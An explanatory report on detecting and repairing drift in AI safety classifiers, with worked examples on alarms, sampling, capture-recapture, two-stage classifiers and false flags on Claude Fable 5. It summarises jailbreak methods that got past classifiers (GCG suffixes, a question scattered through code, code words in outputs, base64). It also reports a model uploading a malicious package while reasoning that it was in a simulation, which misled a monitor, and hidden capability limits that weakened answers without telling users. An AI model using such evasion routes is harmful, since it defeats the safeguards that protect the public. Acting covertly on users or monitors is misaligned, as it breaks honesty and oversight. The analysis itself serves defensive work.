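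Leong also tried an alarm based on betting, called a scan martingale, which needs no separate threshold for each classifier. It converts every score into a p-value, a measure of how unusual the score is compared with the reference, and multiplies an imaginary stake by

0.3 × p^(−0.7)

If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. An ordinary score with a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves the stake, and an unusual one with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. The alarm goes off when a stake that began at 1 reaches 1,000, which takes four such unusual scores in a row. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. Leong ran 50 overlapping bets at a time, so the combined chance of a false alarm was at most 5%.

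That limit does not hold for long streams, because new bets keep starting. It also relies on assumptions about the p-values that Leong did not prove. In practice, the false-alarm rate was 1% or less for all four classifiers. The trade-off was weaker detection, with 100% of changes found for the two small classifiers but only 57% to 77% for the two language models.

An alarm can monitor embeddings as well as scores, so it could react to a change that doesn't affect the scores. Leong's version detected all 120 changes at the first opportunity, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 10%. But a harmless change of subject also shifts the embeddings, so someone would still have to check whether the classifier was missing more harm.

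### Adjusting the classifier after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a method called conformal prediction could keep a classifier's verdicts reliable after an alarm, without new labels. The method replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. The developer takes labelled examples and gives each an error score, which is higher when the classifier gave the correct label less probability. The 90th percentile of those scores becomes the limit. For a new conversation, the set includes each label whose score is within the limit. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the classifier abstains, and the system could send the conversation to a reviewer.

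Coverage is the share of conversations for which the prediction set contains the correct label. It is at least 90% if new conversations resemble the labelled ones. When traffic changes, weighted conformal prediction is meant to restore coverage by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. To find the weights, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old embeddings from new ones.

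| Classifier | Coverage before the change | Paraphrases, unweighted | Paraphrases, weighted | Jailbreaks, unweighted | Jailbreaks, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

Weighting helped DeBERTa considerably but did little for the other three. Their embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for the simple model to separate old data from new perfectly. It therefore classified every labelled example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. This had the same effect as not weighting them, and the software reported no error.

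Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Coverage dropped again for both at 128 dimensions. Leong did not repeat the measurement on the other kinds of change.

Even the good results are hard to interpret. All the labelled examples were harmless and all the new prompts counted as harmful, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how a classifier scores harmful ones. Coverage also rises whenever more sets contain both labels. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained, so the improvement might require sending a large share of traffic to reviewers.

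### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The developer only has to label a fixed set of cases once, and can then rerun it every day, or whenever part of the system changes, and compare the results. Since the cases stay the same, any difference must come from the system or from random variation in its output, not from users. The developer can measure the random variation by running the set twice on the same day.

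If the classifier on the hypothetical service flags 950 of 1,000 known harmful cases on Monday and only 800 of them on Tuesday, something in the system changed overnight. The newly missed cases may help identify the cause. If they are all long conversations, the developer can check for a new limit on input length. The same test would also detect when an old probe no longer works well on a new model, or when a provider has switched model versions without notice.

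The test set has to run through the live product. A copy of the classifier on a developer's computer would have passed every test during the months when Anthropic's contractor traffic bypassed the deployed one. Sending a few harmful test cases through each platform would have shown that nothing was flagging them.

The grading must stay the same too. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that minor design choices, such as the order of answer options, can change a result, and it recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce it. Scoring different kinds of case separately also helps. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic groups single messages as clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous. A model that had only become more cautious would probably do better on the concerning messages and worse on the benign ones, and a combined score could hide both changes.

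Testing a classifier on a fixed set of prompts cannot show that it misses kinds of harm absent from that set. If Piet and colleagues had kept testing their unchanged jailbreak detector on the first month's prompts, they would have gotten the same result every time, even as the detector missed more and more of the newer jailbreaks.

The choice of cases can also make a poor detector look good. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that specialised detectors on the market recognised some known jailbreak patterns but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that testers asked directly or in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. A test set of well-known jailbreaks would have missed this weakness. Developers can add new attacks as they learn of them, but they should report results for old and new cases separately, or a harder test will look like drift.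 If they also train the classifier on the cases it missed, its score on those cases will improve more than its detection of other harm.

### Labelling samples of unflagged traffic

To find misses of an unknown kind, people have to read conversations that the classifier passed. On the invented service, 500 of the 9,980,510 unflagged conversations are misses, about one in 20,000. A random sample of 60,000 would contain about three. Reading that sample at a minute per conversation would take 1,000 hours.

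Finding exactly three would give an estimate of

3 ÷ 60,000 × 9,980,510 ≈ 499 misses a week,

but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 103 to 1,458. Together with the 9,500 correct flags, this puts the detection rate somewhere between 87% and 99%. If detection then fell to 80%, a second sample of the same size would contain about twelve misses. Counts as far apart as three and twelve would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, so 60,000 labels a week are barely enough to detect a quadrupling of misses.

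Labelling errors matter more when misses are this rare. A reader who wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless conversations as harmful would report 60 false misses in this sample along with the three real ones, so someone has to check every apparent miss. An AI model could do the first reading, but it will overlook some misses. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

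The developer can label fewer conversations by sampling more heavily where misses are more common. Suppose 400 of the 500 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold. The developer labels 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other unflagged conversations.

| Invented example, one week | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
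| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,880,510 |
| Misses among them | 400 | 100 |
| Conversations labelled | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Misses expected in the sample | 20 | 0.05 |
| Conversations represented by each label | 20 | 1,976 |

Labeling these 10,000 conversations finds about 20 misses, compared with half a miss on average in a random sample of the same size. The developer can't simply scale up the combined result, because high-scoring conversations make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic. Doing so would give an estimate of nearly 20,000 misses a week, which is 40 times too many.

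To correct this, the developer gives each miss a weight equal to the number of conversations it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = 20 × (misses found just below the threshold) + 1,976 × (misses found elsewhere)

In a typical week, the estimate is 20 × 20 + 1,976 × 0 = 400. About one week in twenty, the sample includes a low-scoring miss, and the estimate jumps to 2,376. Over many weeks the estimates average the correct 500, but hardly any single week's estimate is close to that.

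The saving applies mainly to misses near the threshold. If a sample of 5,000 low-scoring conversations contains no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit is still 5,900 misses among all low-scoring conversations. The random sample of 60,000 would include about 59,400 low-scoring conversations, and finding no misses in those would lower the limit to about 500.

Drift also affects the two groups differently. Suppose detection falls to 80%, which adds 1,500 misses. If 1,200 of them score just below the threshold, the sample from that group will contain about 80 misses instead of 20, a clear increase. If a new jailbreak causes all 1,500 to score very low, the sample from the lower group still has a 44% chance of containing none, and a developer who samples only near the threshold would never find them.

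### A second detector

Reviewers can use another detector's scores to choose which unflagged conversations to read. These scores are more useful than the original classifier's if the other detector tends to rank confident misses highly. In Leong's experiments with a second classifier, 49 of 100 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes scored below DeBERTa's threshold, including two that had scored below it without a suffix. An alarm that compared DeBERTa's score with Llama Guard's caught 37 of the 49. Using Text-Moderation instead of Llama Guard, it caught 46, even though Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa. Random suffixes of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm only 12% of the time, so it wasn't just reacting to meaningless text.

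The attack had targeted only DeBERTa, which probably explains why even a closely related model could detect it. Another attack used the internal calculations of two other versions of DeBERTa and got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially judged harmful.

These alarms also create a lot of extra reading. Leong set the disagreement threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it, which would be about 500,000 conversations a week on the invented service. A general chat model, GPT-4o mini, flagged 84% of the 49 prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones, but that rate would still produce about 70,000 false flags a week.

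Running a second detector on all traffic can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises computing costs by about 25%. In October 2026 it described a cheaper system called self-assessment. Right after Claude answers, the system prompts it to assess the conversation's safety, including the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused. The system has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June, according to Business Today. Users do not see the assessment, which flags conversations for later investigation but does not block anything. According to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, self-assessment uses ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing.

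On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Business Today's account makes clear that the 78% measures agreement between two detectors, so it excludes harmful conversations that the more expensive classifier missed. Prothom Alo instead gives it as a share of all harmful conversations.

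Self-assessment's true detection rate could be higher or lower than 78%. Suppose the more compute-intensive classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and makes no false flags. Self-assessment then catches 0.78 × 80% = 62.4% of all harmful conversations, plus any it catches among the 20% that the other classifier missed. Its detection rate is 62.4% if it catches none of those and 82.4% if it catches all of them.

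False flags by the more compute-intensive classifier would instead make the 78% figure too low. At that rate, self-assessment would flag 780 of 1,000 conversations the classifier had flagged. If 100 of the 1,000 were harmless and self-assessment correctly passed them all, it would have caught 780 of the 900 harmful ones, or 87%.

Self-assessment also relies on the model that gave the answer, so a cover story that persuaded Claude to help might persuade it that the conversation was safe. But asking the model afterwards could catch some harmful answers, because models sometimes answer queries that they recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries that it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

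There is some evidence that self-assessment can recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm. Prothom Alo reports that it identified 90% of certain fraud and cyberattack threats even though researchers had left examples of them out of its training data. However, the large language model had probably already learned a great deal about fraud and hacking from other sources. The newspaper adds that in August the system found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related abuse linked to one customer. The system is therefore useful, but this count doesn't show how many other incidents it missed.

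A developer can use the agreement rate to watch for drift. If it fell from 78% to 65%, either the traffic or at least one of the detectors would have changed. Running a fixed test set through both detectors could help show which.

### Estimating what both detectors miss

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see what share of a new catch is marked.

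Suppose the developer of the invented service runs the live classifier and an offline model on the same traffic, and people confirm the harmful cases that each finds. The classifier found 800, the offline model found 700, and 620 of these were the same cases. Together they found 800 + 700 − 620 = 880. The classifier caught 620 of the offline model's 700, or 88.6%. If it caught the same share of all harmful cases, the total is

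800 × 700 ÷ 620 ≈ 903,

so both detectors missed about 23.

The method needs confirmed cases because the two detectors may wrongly flag different traffic. If 100 of the classifier's 800 flags were harmless, the correct estimate would be 700 × 700 ÷ 620 ≈ 790 instead of 903. Both detectors must also examine the same traffic. If the offline model received only what the classifier had flagged, every case it found would be an overlap, and the formula would always give zero missed cases.

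The larger problem is the assumption that the detectors find cases independently. If the true total is 1,200, both detectors missed 320 cases, not the estimated 23, because they tend to miss the same ones. The correlation between their misses, φ, is then 0.55. If the total is 1,000, both missed 120 and φ is 0.33, only slightly above the 0.3 in the running example. The counts would be 800, 700 and 620 under any of these totals, so we can't tell from them alone which total is correct.

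Splitting the cases by difficulty can remove part of the error. Suppose the same 880 cases divide by conversation length as follows.

| Invented example, confirmed harmful cases | Short conversations | Long conversations | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the live classifier | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Found by the offline model | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Found by both | 580 | 40 | 620 |
| Found by at least one | 740 | 140 | 880 |
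| Estimated total | 748 | 200 | 903 |
| Estimated missed by both | 8 | 60 | 23 |

Separate estimates for short and long conversations give 68 misses in total, three times the combined estimate. Most are in long conversations, where the detectors overlap least. Dividing the cases further might raise the total again, but it would still leave out cases with a disguise that neither detector ever recognises. When detectors tend to miss the same cases, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

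Capture–recapture could estimate missed cases from the self-assessment figures, but it would require the number of confirmed cases each detector found, including those only self-assessment found. Neither news report gives these numbers.

### Searching stored transcripts

A developer can also search old conversations for missed cases, but the search will miss some too. Anthropic's first search for attacks by Claude on real systems covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth incident, from January 2026 and involving an early version of Opus 4.6, was in a set of transcripts left out of the search, so even a perfectly accurate reviewer could not have found it.

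A much wider search followed, in two stages. An initial scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The wider scope makes another omission of the same kind less likely. Finding all four known incidents is weaker evidence of accuracy, because four successes in four attempts are compatible with a detection rate as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. The two searches also cannot be used for a capture–recapture estimate, because the fourth incident prompted the second search.

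Anthropic also tested some of its newer safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three. New offline monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A second monitor that read the same reasoning might make the same mistake, and capture–recapture would then underestimate the number of missed cases. A developer could measure this weakness by planting invented incidents among the stored transcripts, some with plausible but false reasoning, and counting how many the search finds.

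## Restoring the detection rate and what it costs

A developer who finds that a classifier's detection rate has fallen can lower the flagging threshold the same day, without new data or training. However, the classifier will also flag harmless conversations more often.

### Lowering the threshold

A simple model of the scores shows how many more. Suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful conversations on the invented chat service are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless conversations and 4.74 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 3.09, the classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones, as at the starting point of the running example.

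Drift then moves the harmful mean down to 3.93 and leaves the harmless scores alone, so detection falls to 80%. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. To catch 95% again, the developer therefore needs a threshold of

3.93 − 1.645 ≈ 2.29,

and about 1.1% of harmless conversations score above that.

| Invented example, one week | Threshold | Detection rate | Misses | False-positive rate | False flags |
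|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 3.09 | 95% | 500 | 0.1% | 9,990 |
| After drift | 3.09 | 80% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 9,990 |
| Small repair | 2.89 | 85% | 1,500 | 0.19% | 19,000 |
| Larger repair | 2.65 | 90% | 1,000 | 0.40% | 40,000 |
| Full repair | 2.29 | 95% | 500 | 1.1% | 111,000 |

Each five-point increase in the detection rate catches another 500 harmful conversations, but adds more false flags than the last. Going from 80% to 85% adds about 18 false flags per extra catch, and going from 90% to 95% adds about 142. The full repair, from 80% to 95%, averages 68. If the main model fails on 10% of the conversations the classifier misses, the full repair adds roughly 680 false flags for every harmful outcome prevented. The share of flags that are correct falls from about half before the drift to 8% after the full repair.

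The calculation assumes that drift lowers every harmful score by the same amount. Suppose instead that detection fell to 80% because of the new jailbreak described earlier, which appears in 1,667 harmful conversations and gets past the classifier 95% of the time. If those conversations have scores centred on 1.445, a threshold of 2.29 catches only 20% of them, and overall detection recovers to 86%. Getting back to 95% would mean lowering the threshold to about 0.92, which would produce 1.8 million false flags a week. Lowering the threshold is a reasonable repair when scores have slipped slightly, but it works very poorly against an attack that makes harmful conversations look harmless.

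Anthropic deliberately makes a similar trade. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic chose the margin before launch as a precaution, not to repair drift, but it has the same effect as a lower threshold.

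### Two-stage classifiers

A second stage greatly reduces the number of false interventions at a low threshold, because the conversations that the first stage flags go to a stronger classifier instead of triggering an intervention. Suppose the drifted classifier becomes the first stage, and a second classifier confirms 98% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. For the system to catch 95% of harmful conversations, the first stage has to catch about 97%, which takes a threshold of 2.06. It then passes on about 207,000 conversations a week, or 2.1% of traffic. Only about 1,970 harmless ones end in an intervention, a fifth of the number before the drift. This reduction depends on the second classifier clearing most of the harmless conversations that the first one flags. If it confirmed 10% of them, 19,700 would end in an intervention.

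*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a system to stop jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a constitution, a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this earlier system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

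It was vulnerable because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a harmful question through a long piece of code and telling the model to reassemble it. Other attackers had the model use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the output looked innocent by itself. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

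Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It used 50% more compute than the pair. They then added a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on the main model's activations replaced the smaller classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system decided those cases by a weighted average of the two scores.

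The researchers paid outsiders to attack all four versions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
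| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. In the researchers' own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two-classifier version refused less often than the final one. These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so they are intervention rates, not false-positive rates.

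The savings in computing are much better established than the gain in robustness. If the first and final systems were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the target questions and rewards partway through. No attacker of the final system found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. Expert attackers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

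As in any such chain, later stages can't catch what the first stage misses. The probe is also tied to one model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the developer has to test it again for each new model. The share of traffic passed to the second stage is a poor indicator of drift. If the first stage on the invented service drifted from 97% detection to 80%, the number of conversations reaching the second stage would fall by less than 1%, because nearly all of them are harmless.

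### Retraining

Retraining can teach a classifier to recognise what it now misses without making it flag everything that looks slightly suspicious. Retraining a probe takes fairly little data and human work. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data and found that using more did not help. They took the labels from a larger classifier, so people did not have to relabel the exchanges, but a probe trained this way can learn the larger classifier's mistakes.

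A text classifier takes longer to repair. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. By 30 June, less than three weeks later and under unusual pressure, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so by its own account the repair did little to hinder attackers.

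The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new one. A retrained classifier may also reach some users later than others. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in its own products on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. Until those platforms were updated, the same model had different safeguards depending on where a customer used it.

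Retraining the classifier at every model update would prevent some of these gaps, but each retraining requires testing and can introduce new errors. This is another reason to test the old classifier before retraining it.

### Adding a layer of a different kind

A developer can also keep the drifted classifier and add a check that fails on different cases, as rules did beside model judges in Yang's tests. Cunningham and colleagues found the same advantage in a probe. On jailbreak attempts, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and an external classifier's was lower than that between two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The researchers chose each combination's weights using the same attacks they scored it on, so the measured improvement is probably somewhat overstated. Equal weights worked nearly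 as well, though, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Building and testing a new layer can take longer than retraining an old one, and the new layer adds its own false flags. The seven-layer stack that refused 83% of harmless test prompts is an extreme case of such false flags. For long transcripts, reminders and repeated checks may be easier to try first, though they help only in some conditions. None of these additions helps with a case that is hard for every available method.

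A new layer causes fewer refusals if it only flags conversations for later review, as Claude's self-assessment does. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives the self-assessment's false-positive rate as 1%. At that rate, the invented service would have 99,900 false flags a week. Refusing that many harmless conversations would be intolerable, but having another model check them could be manageable.

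### What to do when an alarm goes off

All of these repairs except lowering the threshold take time, so the developer has to decide how to handle traffic in the meantime. Since an alarm doesn't identify which conversations are harmful, the fallback has to treat a whole group of conversations the same way.

Suppose the alarm points to long conversations. They make up 10% of traffic on the invented service, or a million a week, and include 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful conversations. The classifier catches 60% of those 4,000, and the model fails on 48% of the 1,600 it misses. The developer can block all long conversations, send them to a stronger classifier that catches 90% with the same false-positive rate, or let them continue and review them later.

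| Invented example, long conversations in one week | Harmless conversations stopped | Harmful outcomes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | About 1,000 | 768 | None |
| Block all | 996,000 | 0 | None |
| Stronger classifier | About 1,000 | 192 | 1 million classifier runs |
| Continue with review | About 1,000 | 768 | Up to 1 million reviews |

Blocking works immediately and needs no further judgement, but here it stops more than 600 harmless conversations for each harmful one the classifier would have missed. It also fails if the alarm flagged the wrong group, or if attackers split a long conversation into several short ones. Few services could keep blocking for the weeks retraining takes.

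The stronger classifier is a better choice if the developer has already tested it and has enough computing power to run it, though users wait slightly longer for each answer. In the example, the stronger classifier still misses 400 conversations, and it would miss more if it shared the weakness that set off the alarm.

Review produces labels for retraining without interrupting anyone, but harmful answers reach users before reviewers read them. Reading every long conversation would take about 16,700 hours a week at a minute each, so reviewers would have to work from a sample. Review may be enough for spam, where closing an account stops most of the damage, but it is a poor fallback for weapons, where an attacker may need only one answer. Review also depends on how traffic is recorded. According to The Next Web, nobody could later find the flagged traffic on Anthropic's contractor platforms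 without going back to the raw transcripts.

Handing a flagged request to a less capable model is a middle option between blocking it and letting the conversation continue. Anthropic does this for individual flags on Fable 5, sending cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. A legitimate user who is wrongly flagged can then still get an answer, though a weaker one, which makes a low threshold easier to defend.

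A flag's effect on the user depends on the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that a flag caused an automatic handover to another model in Anthropic's own apps, but a refusal through the API unless the developer had set up a fallback. Independent evaluators who used Claude Code had to search its logs to learn which answers came from Opus. False flags can also cost money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, customers pay for a request blocked before any output only if the flag came from the biology, distillation or model-development classifiers. Anthropic says it charges for these requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these three categories.

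### False flags on Claude Fable 5

Users of Fable 5 experienced a very wide safety margin firsthand. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a handover. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one the next day. The model was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards.

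Such cases can't show that Anthropic's estimate was wrong, although IlSoftware.it presents them as evidence that it was. On a service with millions of sessions, a rate below 5% could still include a great many absurd flags. The rate is also an average, so it could be much higher in some professions than in others. A biologist could get a handover in nearly every session while most programmers never saw one.

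The loudest criticism in June concerned hidden limits on the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model also weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden limits "appalling", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for research that it prevented others from doing. A lower false-positive rate would not address these complaints about secrecy and power.

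Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, which may have increased false positives. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might get more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

False flags have since both risen and fallen. The late-June cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, while the August update cut biology handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure is probably the August reduction,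 not a further one.

Fable 5.1 still has considerable restrictions. Anthropic says that it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code and produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. On its help page, Anthropic warns people who do cybersecurity work to expect frequent handovers, and does not recommend either Fable model for professional biology research. It has published no detection rate for any of these versions.

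### Whether the false flags are worth it

Those who accept the false flags argue that the possible harm is large enough to justify them. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and that such people know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It also argues that the alternative to a broad classifier was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, defended the release but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company could tune them over time.

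This argument works only if the harm is enormous, because the cases are so rare. In the threshold example, the full repair produced 68 false flags per extra catch when one conversation in a thousand was harmful. If only one in a million were harmful, it would produce about 68,000. That could still be worth accepting to stop a weapon that might kill many thousands of people, but hardly to stop spam.

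Critics point to the work that the safeguards prevent. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions on AI development would hinder research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress. Anthropic concedes part of the point about biology, citing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

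The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where the blocked work is often defensive. Anthropic writes that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, yet it knowingly blocks a large fraction of requests that it considers low-risk. A false positive can leave a vulnerability unfixed. Users may also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's classifiers no longer protect against misuse by any of them.

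Treating verified users differently avoids part of this conflict. Anthropic runs verification programmes that give approved cybersecurity and life-science users access with fewer restrictions, although Opus 5.5 is not yet part of the cybersecurity programme. If harmful requests are a hundred times rarer among verified users, each extra catch comes with about a hundred times as many false flags, so a higher threshold makes sense for them. This approach depends on how good the vetting is. An attacker who gets a job at an approved laboratory also gets the looser safeguards, and Anthropic feared that someone could have gained them in a similar way through its contractors.
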